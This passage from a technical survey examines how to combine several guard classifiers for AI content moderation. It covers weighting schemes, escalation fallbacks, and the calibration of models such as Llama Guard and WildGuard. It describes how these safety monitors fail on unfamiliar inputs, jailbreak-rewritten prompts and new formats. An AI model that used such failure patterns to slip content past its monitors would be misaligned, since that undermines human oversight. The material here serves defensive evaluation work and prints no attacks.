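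$$w_i' = \frac{\delta_i w_i}{\sum_j \delta_j w_j}.$$

Softening keeps the weight and moves the member's probability towards 50% by shrinking its log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'} = \delta_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Removal sets the weight to zero if the factor is below a cut-off, then rescales the other weights.

The table applies each operation to the running example with a factor of 0.25 for A and 1 for B and C. The last two columns show the results if B and C return less confident scores of 0.60 and 0.57.

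| Operation on A | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool, B and C less sure | Logarithmic pool, B and C less sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Softening (A's score becomes 0.27) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Down-weighting (A's weight becomes 0.11) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Removal | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

With the original scores, both pools flag the request under all three operations. When the scores from B and C are less confident, both pools still flag it after removal, neither does after softening, and only the linear pool does after down-weighting.

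In a logarithmic pool, softening and down-weighting both multiply A's contribution by 0.25. They differ only in the total weight the system divides by, so they always give the same decision at a threshold of 0.5. In a linear pool, softening reduces the pull of an extreme score less than down-weighting does. Softening moves A's score from 0.48 below the midpoint to 0.23 below, which cuts its pull to about half, while down-weighting cuts it to a quarter.

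Removing a member and softening its score can also lead to different decisions at other thresholds. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 0.1, and B and C both give a harmless prompt a score of 0.05. If A's factor is 0, removing A leaves a pooled score of 0.05, and the system allows the prompt. Softening changes A's score to 0.50, which raises the linear pool to 0.20 and the logarithmic pool to 0.12, so the system blocks the prompt. A score of 0.50 is neutral only if half of all inputs are unsafe. If 7% are unsafe, a member with no evidence should return 0.07, so developers can shrink the member's log-odds towards those of 0.07 rather than 0.50.

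Removing members avoids this problem but depends on a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, a member with a factor of 0.31 keeps its full weight and one with 0.29 gets none. Reliability estimates are rarely accurate enough to justify treating the two so differently.

### UNO and the deviation ratio

*UNO* ("Uncertainty-aware Noisy-Or"; Tian, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) is a complete method for robots with several sensors, built around softening. In the experiments, one network labels every pixel of a colour image with the class of object it shows, and another does the same from a depth image.

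The method first measures each network's uncertainty on the new image and averages it over the pixels. It then compares this average, $\mu_{\text{test}}$, with the mean and standard deviation of the same measure on the training images:

$$\delta = \frac{\mu_{\text{train}}}{\mu_{\text{train}} + \max(0,\ \mu_{\text{test}} - \mu_{\text{train}} - \sigma_{\text{train}})}.$$

Suppose a network's entropy on the training images averages 0.20 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An image with an entropy of 0.25 bits or less has a deviation ratio of 1, so ordinary variation doesn't lower it. An image with 0.85 bits is 0.60 above that threshold, so its ratio is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.60) = 0.25.

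UNO computes a ratio for each of several uncertainty measures and keeps the smallest. It multiplies the network's logits, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities, by this ratio. With two labels, this is the softening formula above. UNO then combines the networks by applying the normalised noisy-or rule to every class. Noisy-or has no weights to lower, so softening is a natural way to reduce a member's influence.

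If A has a deviation ratio of 0.25 in the running example, the linear and logarithmic pools rise to 0.62 and 0.67, the softened values already shown. Normalised noisy-or rises from 0.496 to 0.54, so all three now flag the request. The ratio would have to come from a measure such as distance from A's training data, because A is confidently wrong and so its own entropy is low.

Tian and colleagues tried four uncertainty measures: the entropy of a single pass, the predictive entropy of repeated dropout passes, the mutual information of those repeated passes, and a "temperature". The temperature comes from a small extra network that learns how much to scale the logits at each pixel. The table shows the average deviation ratio of the damaged sensor's network. A ratio of 1.00 means the measure did not react.

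| Damage | Entropy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog, colour | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Motion blur, colour | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Blackout, colour | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Impulse noise, colour | 0.26 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Shot noise, depth | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Impulse noise, depth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

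Every measure fails to detect some kind of damage. Mutual information reacts most strongly to motion blur but misses impulse noise on both sensors, while temperature misses motion blur. Both entropies miss impulse noise on the depth sensor. Taking the minimum compensates for many of these failures because one sensitive measure is enough to soften the network's output, but one oversensitive measure can also soften the output of a network that is working well.

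The final version of UNO uses only entropy and temperature, since the other two measures need several passes. Tian and colleagues compared it with plain noisy-or and with SSMA, a network that learns to merge colour and depth features. They trained everything on simulated scenes with no fog or moderate fog. They scored each method from 0 to 100 by mean intersection-over-union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by their combined area and averages over classes.

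| Test images | Plain noisy-or | SSMA | UNO | UNO with SSMA as a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 82.6 | 87.4 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| Heavy fog | 76.5 | 82.6 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| Motion blur, colour | 72.8 | 73.9 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Blackout, colour | 70.8 | 33.0 | 79.7 | 79.1 |
| Impulse noise, depth | 47.5 | 42.9 | 64.8 | 62.0 |
| Average of all 12 conditions | 71.8 | 62.5 | 78.4 | 80.0 |

SSMA does better than UNO on clear images and in heavy fog, which is a stronger version of a condition in its training data. It does much worse when a sensor fails in a new way. Adding SSMA to UNO as another member, with its predictions softened according to the worse of the two sensors, recovers most of its advantage on clear images. Rescaling the logits by a fixed amount did not help, and noisy-or then averaged 71.6.

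The gains follow the pattern in the sensitivity table. In heavy fog, where entropy and temperature barely change, UNO improves on plain noisy-or by only 1.2 points. Entropy alone averages 76.9, compared with 78.4 for the minimum of entropy and temperature. The two versions differ by less than half a point on 11 of the 12 conditions, so nearly all the benefit of adding temperature comes from impulse noise on the depth sensor.

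These results are for image segmentation in a simulator, which differs from content moderation in three important ways. The tests damaged either the colour image or the depth image, so one of the two was always intact, whereas guard models usually all read the same text. Uncertainty can also be averaged over thousands of pixels in an image, while a guard model may return one score per prompt. Finally, segmentation picks the class with the highest score, so it avoids the threshold problem that softening creates for a safety classifier.

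### Disagreement, bounded weights and credibility

Instead of estimating each member's reliability, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, use the disagreement among members. Their method computes a gate for each class $c$:

$$\Gamma_c = 1 - e^{-\bar p_c/(k_c s_c)},$$

where $\bar p_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the members' probabilities for that class, and $k_c$ is a learned sensitivity. It multiplies every member's probability for the class by the same $\Gamma_c$ and rescales.

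In the running example, the mean is 0.54 for "unsafe" and 0.46 for "safe", and the standard deviation is 0.46 for both. With $k_c = 1$, the gates are 0.69 and 0.63. A's score rises from 0.020 to 0.022 and the linear pool from 0.54 to 0.55. The method slightly favours the label with the higher average, but it can't single out A because all members share the gates. Gillis and colleagues designed it for networks trained on the same task, where there may be no reason to distrust any particular member.

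Their rule for abstaining is more useful here. The system makes a prediction only if

$$\frac{\bar p_1 - \bar p_2}{s_1 + s_2} > k,$$

where 1 and 2 are the two likeliest classes. In the running example the ratio is 0.08/0.92, or 0.09, so the system would abstain at $k = 1$. A related score detected unfamiliar images with an AUC of 0.941 for ensembles of five, about the same as mutual information. Gillis and colleagues claim lower cost, not better accuracy. With 100 members and 1,000 classes, the score was 320 times as fast as a measure that compares every pair of members, but a few guard models with two labels leave little computation to save. Training with the gates had mixed effects on calibration. In one ensemble of five networks it lowered expected calibration error from 0.049 to 0.023, and in another, with five output layers on a shared network, it raised the error from 0.074 to 0.111.

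A different design treats one member as the main source and adjusts only the other. Ovanger, Harris and Keitt (2026), in *Adaptive Evidence Weighting for Audio-Spatiotemporal Fusion*, combine a classifier that identifies birds by sound with a model that predicts species from place and date:

$$\ln p(y) = \ln p_{\text{audio}}(y) + \omega(x)\ln p_{\text{context}}(y) + \text{constant}.$$

A small network sets $\omega(x)$ for each recording, using the confidence, entropy and margin of both models, and the time and place. If $\omega(x)$ is zero, the result is the audio classifier's own prediction.

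On a dataset of 264 species, the audio classifier alone had an accuracy of 0.806. Adding the context model raised accuracy to 0.808 with a fixed weight and 0.826 with an adaptive weight, even though the context model alone had an accuracy of only 0.030. A source that is nearly useless by itself can therefore help if the system uses it selectively. On a second benchmark, BirdSet, there was no gain: the AUC was 0.832 with context and 0.833 without.

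Ovanger and colleagues argue that the design limits the damage from a misleading context model because $\omega(x)$ has a maximum and can fall to zero. But limiting the weight only loosely limits the model's influence. If B were the main member in the running example and A the secondary one, a weight of 1 on A would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.16. The system would flag the request only if the weight stayed below 0.56. The maximum in this design is learned and can be as high as 10, so the protection comes mostly from the small network choosing suitable weights.

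Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, base the weights on what happens when a member is left out. They train a probabilistic model to predict the right answer $Y$ from all the members' outputs $\mathbf p$ and an embedding $z$ of the question. A member's credibility is the change in this prediction without it:

$$c_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid \mathbf p, z)\,\|\,P(Y\mid \mathbf p\setminus p_i, z)\bigr).$$

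$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The weights are the credibilities, rescaled to sum to one.

This quantity measures influence, which is the same as reliability only if the model has already learned when to discount each member. If the system used an equally weighted linear pool instead of the trained model, leaving out A would raise the score from 0.54 to 0.80, while leaving out B or C would lower it by less, to 0.36 or 0.46. A would get a weight of 0.68 because it disagrees with the others, and the final score would fall to 0.29. A trained model could avoid this, but it needs labelled examples in the language of the request.

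Tenali and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions, using one language model with three prompts that told it to act as a medical, physics or computer science expert. Accuracy was 66.54% both with weights adapted to the question and with fixed weights, although they conclude that adapting the weights improves performance. Always using the expert for the question's subject gave 67.16%. A variant that uses the probabilistic model's prediction directly had the lowest calibration error of the methods that combined the experts, but lower accuracy, at 64.83%.

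Such small gains make fixed weights worth considering again. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) has the developer set an acceptable loss $\tau$ on a reference mix of labels, then looks for fixed weights that meet this target while making the ensemble as insensitive as possible to changes in the mix. A higher $\tau$ allows more stability. This approach doesn't need a reliability estimate for each input, but it can't adjust the weights when a prompt is unfamiliar to one member.

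### Silencing a correct alarm

All the operations on a doubtful member reduce its influence, whether it scores a prompt as safe or unsafe. For a safety system, these two cases have different consequences. Suppose another harmful prompt gets scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90 from A, B and C. With equal weights the linear pool is 0.53, so the system flags the prompt. Now suppose the prompt is unlike C's training data and C's factor is 0.25, even though C is right. Softening lowers the pool to 0.44, down-weighting to 0.41 and removal to 0.35. The system misses the prompt in every case because it has reduced the influence of the only member that scored it as unsafe.

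This can easily happen, since a classifier can recognise the harmful part of an otherwise unfamiliar input. One remedy might be to soften only scores below 0.5. A doubtful "safe" would then count for less, as A's does in the running example, while a doubtful "unsafe" would keep its full strength. Lowering the threshold would also catch more harmful prompts, but it would cause more false alarms on familiar inputs.

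The one-sided rule causes more false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a garbled but harmless message gets scores of 0.95, 0.35 and 0.30, and the first member is the doubtful one. Ordinary softening gives a combined score of 0.44 and lets the message through, while the one-sided rule leaves the score at 0.53 and blocks it. Some classifiers return high scores for almost anything strange, and the rule would be a poor choice for them. Another option is to send the message for a second check when a doubtful member gives it a high score.

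### When no member is reliable

Down-weighting, like a gate whose weights must sum to one, ignores how reliable the members are overall. Three factors of 0.05 give the same weights as three of 0.95. Softening moves the combined score towards 0.5 when the factors are low, but a threshold still turns that score into a decision. With a factor of 0.1 for every member in the running example, the linear pool falls from 0.54 to 0.49 and the system lets the request through on almost no evidence. A system should therefore check the factors before rescaling them, and use a fallback if even the largest is too low.

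The main fallbacks are to block the input, escalate it to a stronger model, or ask a person. The table compares their expected losses, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 9. The calculation uses a recall and specificity of 0.9 for the stronger model and excludes the cost of running it.

| Action | Cost if 7% of doubtful inputs are unsafe | Cost if 50% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Let through | 0.63 | 4.50 |
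| Block | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Use the stronger model | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Blocking all doubtful inputs leads to a greater loss than letting them all through when few of them are unsafe. It would also most affect people who write in languages that the ensemble's members don't cover. If a reviewer is always right, the only loss is the cost of the review, so asking a person is worthwhile when that cost is below the lowest figure in the column.

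Escalation is common in guard systems, though usually to save computation. GuardChain, from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), uses a text filter, then a small classifier, then a larger model. Each of the first two stages can block a prompt, allow it, or pass it on if the score is within 0.15 of the decision boundary. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea within one classifier, which evaluates its more compute-intensive terms only if the others give an uncertain score.

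GuardChain's rule would miss A's confident error in the running example, as would the entropy rule that Lee and colleagues compared with SafeRoute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a poorly calibrated first stage either escalates too many easy cases or keeps hard ones that it gets wrong. A committee can also escalate when its members disagree, which can happen even when each is confident. The abstention rule from *Variance-Gated Ensembles* would escalate the request in the running example.

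Escalation can also involve a large share of traffic. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter classifier with an eight-billion-parameter guard model. At a threshold of 0.95, the system escalated 43% of prompts and had an F1 of 77.4 on them. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased F1 to 81.1, but the larger model had to check 62% of prompts.

A stronger model helps only if it can handle the input. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a two-stage system for photographs of insured maize. Missing damage costs a farmer a payout, while a false alarm only adds a review, so the first network escalates any image whose probability of damage exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the system caught 97.4% of damaged crops and ran the second network on 13.2% fewer images. At 0.6, it ran the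 second network on 22.6% fewer images but caught only 92.9% of damaged crops.

When the researchers damaged the first network's images, it escalated more of them. The second network remained accurate, but it always received clean copies. The experiment therefore shows the value of a backup with its own input source, and a larger guard model reading the same damaged text would not have such a source.

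A system can also send a doubtful request to a more cautious chatbot. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied systems that choose which chatbot answers each request. They withheld whole categories of harmful request from training, then compared choosing a chatbot for each request with always using the one that did best on the training data. With 44 chatbots available, choosing for each request lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 11.3% to 8.2%. With two, it lowered the rate by less than one percentage point. The chatbot with the fewest harmful answers also refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median chatbot, so using it as the fallback reduces harmful answers partly at the expense of more false alarms.

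A filter can send human reviewers more requests than they can handle. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a filter for language models connected to outside tools, which referred 3,424 of 5,000 requests (68.5%) to human reviewers. A language model added to screen these referrals denied 1,492 of them, reducing the queue to 38.6% of all requests. Of the denied requests, 1,443 were malicious and 49 were harmless, which raised the share of harmless requests refused without human review from 1.5% to 4.7%. About 70% of the test requests were malicious, so the queue on ordinary traffic could be very different.

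Distribution shift can overwhelm any fallback that has limited capacity. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that act only when they can meet a target precision and abstain otherwise. When the researchers changed the outcomes for some inputs but not the inputs, a 5% shift made the recalibrated system abstain on roughly half the cases it would otherwise have handled, and a 10% shift made it abstain on every case. A review team sized for normal traffic couldn't review that many cases, so the developer also has to decide in advance whether the system blocks or allows inputs while the review queue is full.

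## Miscalibration on unfamiliar inputs

Many weighting schemes use a member's confidence, or a quantity derived from it, as the reliability factor. This is often reasonable on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, however, a member can be very confident and wrong, and the scheme then gives the most weight to the least reliable member.

### Confidence weights in the running example

A member's entropy is lowest when it is most certain, so one minus the entropy in bits is an obvious choice of weight:

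$$w_i = \frac{1-H(p_i)}{\sum_j \bigl(1-H(p_j)\bigr)}.$$

One minus the entropy is 0.86 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.12 for C. The table shows the rescaled weights beside those from two other measures of confidence.

| Basis of the weights | A | B | C | Linear pool | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.54 | flag |
| Confidence | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.51 | flag |
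| Margin | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.47 | let through |
| One minus entropy | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.38 | let through |

A ranks first and C last on all three measures. Plain confidence does the least harm because it only ranges from 0.5 to 1, which keeps the weights close to equal. Schemes that respond more sharply to confidence do more harm here. In a logarithmic pool, the entropy weights lower the score from 0.43 to 0.20.

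The problem is A's calibration, not the formula. Suppose A still labelled the request "safe" but with a confidence of 0.60, matching its 60% accuracy in this language. Its score would be 0.40, the entropy weights would be 0.04, 0.78 and 0.17, and the pooled score would rise to 0.84. With calibrated members, entropy weighting would do much better than equal weights.

### Why classifiers stay confident

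Most neural classifiers end with a linear step that turns the features $f(x)$ into log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = v^{\top} f(x) + b.$$

Suppose a classifier has one feature, with $v = 2$ and $b = 0$, and its training examples have feature values between −2 and 2. At a value of 2, the log-odds are 4 and P(unsafe) is 0.98. For an unusual input with a value of 6, the log-odds are 12 and P(unsafe) is 0.999994. The formula has no term that moves the score back towards 0.5 as the feature leaves the range of the training data.

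Training also contributes to overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Raising the log-odds of a correct answer from 4 to 8 cuts the log loss from 0.018 to 0.0003, so training keeps rewarding extra confidence on examples the classifier already gets right. It doesn't penalise overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs because the training data contains none.

An unfamiliar input can also fail to trigger the features that indicate harm, and A probably fails in this way. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave guard models a prompt consisting of a single space. WildGuard returned "safe" with a probability of 99.5%, Llama Guard 2 with 98.9% and Llama Guard 3 with 90.5%. The label is right, because a blank prompt is harmless, but the probabilities show what these models return when they find no evidence of harm. A model may treat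 a request in a language it can't read much like a blank prompt. The default depends on training, since the defensive fine-tune of Llama Guard gave the blank prompt only a 29.4% probability of being safe.

A familiar fragment in an unfamiliar setting can cause the opposite error. Lek and colleagues revealed the prompts in XSTest to several guard models in steps of 10%. P(unsafe) often jumped from a low value to near certainty when a single suggestive phrase appeared. In another test, they paired the same safe responses with safe and unsafe prompts and asked the models to judge only the response. Qwen3Guard flagged 42 percentage points more of the responses when the prompt was unsafe. Harmful responses usually follow harmful prompts in training data, so a model can do well there by judging the prompt, but it will then wrongly flag a chatbot's refusal of a harmful request.

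### Measured calibration of guard models

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), an early large test, compared ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising clicks. Calibration got worse with every method as the shift increased. Corrections fitted on unshifted held-out data lost much of their benefit under shift, while averages over several separately trained networks held up best.

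Liu and colleagues studied the question in guard models, testing nine models on 12 benchmarks. The table gives the ECE, in percent, of four of the models on prompts.

| | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard, defensive fine-tune | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's set | 9.0 | 13.9 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| ToxicChat | 11.0 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 19.8 |
| Simple Safety Tests | 32.6 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
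| AEGIS | 29.6 | 33.4 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| XSTest | 20.5 | 13.9 | 23.5 | 5.0 |
| HarmBench | 68.1 | 8.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 |
| WildGuardMix | 28.6 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 19.7 |

Which of the four classifiers is best calibrated depends on the dataset. Llama Guard has the lowest calibration error on OpenAI's dataset and WildGuard has the highest, but their positions are reversed on HarmBench. A developer who uses one dataset to decide which classifier's confidence scores to trust could choose a badly calibrated classifier for another.

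Miscalibration was worse on prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% for the six models that can judge prompts, compared with 12.1% to 30.8% for all nine models on the corresponding responses. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because the three versions of Llama Guard had high errors on short, medium and long jailbreaks alike.

WildGuard had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on these jailbreaks, 34.9%, and an F1 of 92.8%. Liu and colleagues cite this as a warning about its reliability, but the two figures suggest an unusual kind of miscalibration, too little confidence in correct predictions. An F1 of 92.8% is possible only if the classifier mislabels at most 13.4% of prompts, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe ones. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than this error rate, so if both figures describe the same predictions,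 at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence in correct predictions. A confidence-weighted ensemble would then give WildGuard too little weight on jailbreaks that it detects.

Llama Guard's calibration error of 68.1% on HarmBench is more worrying. This set contains only unsafe prompts, and the model missed 49.8% of them. By the same reasoning, its wrong answers must have had an average confidence of at least 0.86 and its right answers at most 0.64. Its confidence would therefore be misleading even for deciding which of its own answers to trust.

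Like A, the Llama Guard models tended to err towards "safe". On WildGuardMix prompts, the original Llama Guard missed 60.9% of unsafe prompts and raised false alarms on 2.4% of safe ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% and raised false alarms on 4.4%.

A classifier's calibration can also depend on which chatbot wrote the response. When Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreaks by chatbot, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for Qwen and 37.3% for Koala. Each group had only about 60 responses, so the exact values are uncertain, but calibration measured on one chatbot's responses may not hold for another's.

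Newer models still have this problem. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. The table also gives the average log loss, which penalises confident errors most heavily.

| | Average ECE (%) | Range across datasets (%) | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 1.9–16.0 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.5–26.6 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 2.1–23.8 | 0.48 |
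| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 3.4–27.1 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 3.2–26.9 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8 | 3.3–65.4 | 0.63 |

Lek and colleagues emphasise LLaDA-Guard's advantage over Qwen3Guard, but LLaDA-Guard leads Llama Guard 3 by less than one point and did worse on two of the seven datasets. The log losses separate the models more clearly. Llama Guard 4 has a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but more than three times the log loss. ECE hardly distinguishes a wrong answer with 0.99 confidence from one with 0.999999, while the log loss is 4.6 for the first and 13.8 for the second. Log loss is the more relevant measure for members of a logarithmic pool, where one extreme score can outweigh all the others.

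LLaDA-Guard had a low rate of errors made with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard's rate was substantially higher, even though it ranked prompts very well.

Calibration dropped most in an experiment that changed the input format. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on records of AI agents using tools and on cases where the model must apply a policy supplied with the input. Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an ECE between 2.1% and 9.3% on eight ordinary prompt and response tests, but between 39.5% and 49.2% on the three new formats. Every public guard model tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one format.

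Specialist classifiers did no better outside their specialty. PolicyGuard 4B had an F1 of 87.6 and an ECE of 15.2% on a benchmark of policy violations, but an F1 of 7.1 and an ECE of 45.0% on agent records. The low F1 means that it missed nearly all the unsafe records, and the high ECE means that its confidence was little help in detecting these errors. An ensemble of such specialists would have the same problem as the running example whenever the input format changed.

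These figures are safest to compare within one study. For Qwen3Guard 0.6B on ToxicChat, Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 6.3%, while Lek and colleagues report 15.5% using the model's "strict" mode.

### Correcting scores after training

Developers can correct a finished classifier's scores without retraining it. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised, divides the log-odds $z$ by a constant $T$:

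$$z' = \frac{z}{T}.$$

Developers choose the temperature that minimises log loss on labelled validation data. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. The sign of $z$ doesn't change, so each input keeps its label at a threshold of 0.5. The ranking of inputs by score also stays the same.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested temperature scaling on six general-purpose language models acting as moderators, with about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so every model was overconfident. Scaling reduced expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same distribution.

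The gains were much smaller when Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest and applied them to other datasets. Averaged over all seven prompt datasets, WildGuard's ECE fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. They then tried 100 validation examples from WildGuardMix itself:

| ECE on WildGuardMix prompts (%) | Uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
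|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |

Temperature scaling helped far more with 100 suitable examples than with XSTest's 450 unsuitable ones. Hu's models were also more overconfident to begin with, so the source of the data doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Even with suitable examples, errors of 16% to 20% remained, because a single temperature can't fix a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

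A temperature also can't lower confidence below 0.5. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports an accuracy of about 48% for ShieldGemma 9B on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses. No temperature can make its confidence match that accuracy. If A is wrong on most requests in the new language, its labels have to change as well as its confidence.

Contextual calibration can change labels. It uses the model's output for a blank input as an estimate of its bias and subtracts the corresponding log-odds:

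$$z' = z - z_{\text{blank}}.$$

This correction needs no labelled data. If A had the same bias as Llama Guard 2, which gives a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, the correction would multiply A's odds of "unsafe" by 0.989/0.011, or about 90. A's score for the harmful request would rise from 0.02 to 0.65, and all three members would flag it. But the correction would also raise a harmless prompt's score from 0.02 to 0.65.

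Liu and colleagues' results show both effects. On jailbreak prompts, contextual calibration lowered Llama Guard 2's ECE from 59.6% to 35.0%. WildGuard's default is 99.5% safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, and any score above 0.005 becomes "unsafe". Its ECE fell to 0.1% on HarmBench, where every prompt is unsafe, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's set, where most are safe. Liu and colleagues found contextual calibration more effective than temperature scaling for prompts, but it raised WildGuard's average error from 14.4% to 24.1%. The method also did badly on responses for most models.

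Batch calibration replaces the blank input with the model's average output on a batch of unlabelled inputs. This implicitly treats the batch as balanced between safe and unsafe. On HarmBench, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 8.8% to 23.3% because it treated the model's correct tendency to flag unsafe prompts as a bias.

### Calibrating members before combining them

Temperature scaling never changes a single classifier's decision at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change a committee's decision by changing how much each score contributes. The table applies different temperatures to the running example. The first two pools use equal weights, and the last column uses a linear pool with entropy weights recomputed from the new scores.

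| Temperatures for A, B and C | Scores | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.02, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.27, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0.02, 0.75, 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.27, 0.63, 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

Classifier A still returns "safe" and the other two return "unsafe" in every row. Setting A's temperature to 4 is the same as softening with a factor of 0.25, except that it applies to every input. This change corrects all three pools.

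The third row shows what could happen if developers fitted the temperatures on English prompts. Suppose A is well calibrated in English and needs no correction, while B and C are overconfident and need temperatures of 2. The correction improves the calibration of B and C on the validation data, but it also reduces the influence of the two members that can read the language of the request. As a result, the linear pool lets the request through instead of flagging it.

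In the last row, all members share a temperature of 4. This can't change a logarithmic pool's decision at 0.5, because it only rescales the pooled log-odds. It changes the linear pool's decision because it moves the members' probabilities closer to 0.5, where probability is almost linear in log-odds. The linear pool then behaves more like the logarithmic one. A uniform correction therefore does little to fix the balance among members. Tian and colleagues likewise found that rescaling by a fixed amount did not help their sensor ensemble.

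The clearest case for calibrating ensemble members before combining them comes from object detection. *MoCaE* (Mixture of Calibrated Experts; Oksuz et al., 2023) found that naively combining several detectors could do worse than using one alone, because the most confident detector dominated the output whether or not it was the most accurate. Calibrating each detector first prevented this and made the combination better than its members. However, the calibrators learn from labelled images, so this result depends on having labels for images like those in use. Calibrated members also don't guarantee a calibrated ensemble, since averaging their scores introduces the underconfidence that Ranjan and Gneiting described.

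### Repairs during training

Developers who can retrain a guard model may be able to give it better-behaved confidence from the start. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases from public datasets and used a language model to write versions of each one as a conversation, an agent's record and an exchange among several agents. During training, they compared the model's confidence $c$ on one version with $r$, the average probability that it gave to the right label on the other versions. The loss includes

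$$\lambda_{\text{over}}\max(0,\,c-r-\delta_+)^2 + \lambda_{\text{under}}\max(0,\,r-c-\delta_-)^2,$$

where $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ are small tolerances. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.98 on a prompt but gives the right label probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three other versions. Then $r$ is 0.5, and the loss pushes the confidence down. Setting $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ higher than $\lambda_{\text{under}}$ penalises overconfidence more.

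They compared this with corrections that developers apply after training. One of these, Thermometer, trains an auxiliary model to predict a suitable temperature.

| ECE (%) | Agent records | Policy violations | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Contextual calibration | 17.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 |
| Thermometer | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
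| Calibration loss during training | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

F1 changed by at most about two points in any column, so almost all the benefit is better-calibrated confidence. This is the best evidence in the guard-model literature that calibration can transfer to new formats, though the formats were not entirely new. The training data included agent records, and the first benchmark tests a different way of writing them. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the method works for new subjects, tools or kinds of failure.

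In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave a differently worded refusal only 0.41. To make scores more consistent, they generated paraphrases of a response, chose one target score for the set, and trained the model to return that score for all of them. This method needs no safety labels. Using the average as the target made the scores consistent partly by pushing them towards "safe", and accuracy fell. They therefore used a lower or higher percentile, depending on the shape of the distribution of the paraphrases' scores.

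The training had mixed effects on calibration. On BeaverTails, expected calibration error fell from 28.3% to 18.5% for Llama Guard 3 1B but rose from 8.7% to 12.7% for Granite Guardian 8B, which was much better calibrated before the training. Adding temperature scaling afterward reduced these errors to 12.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

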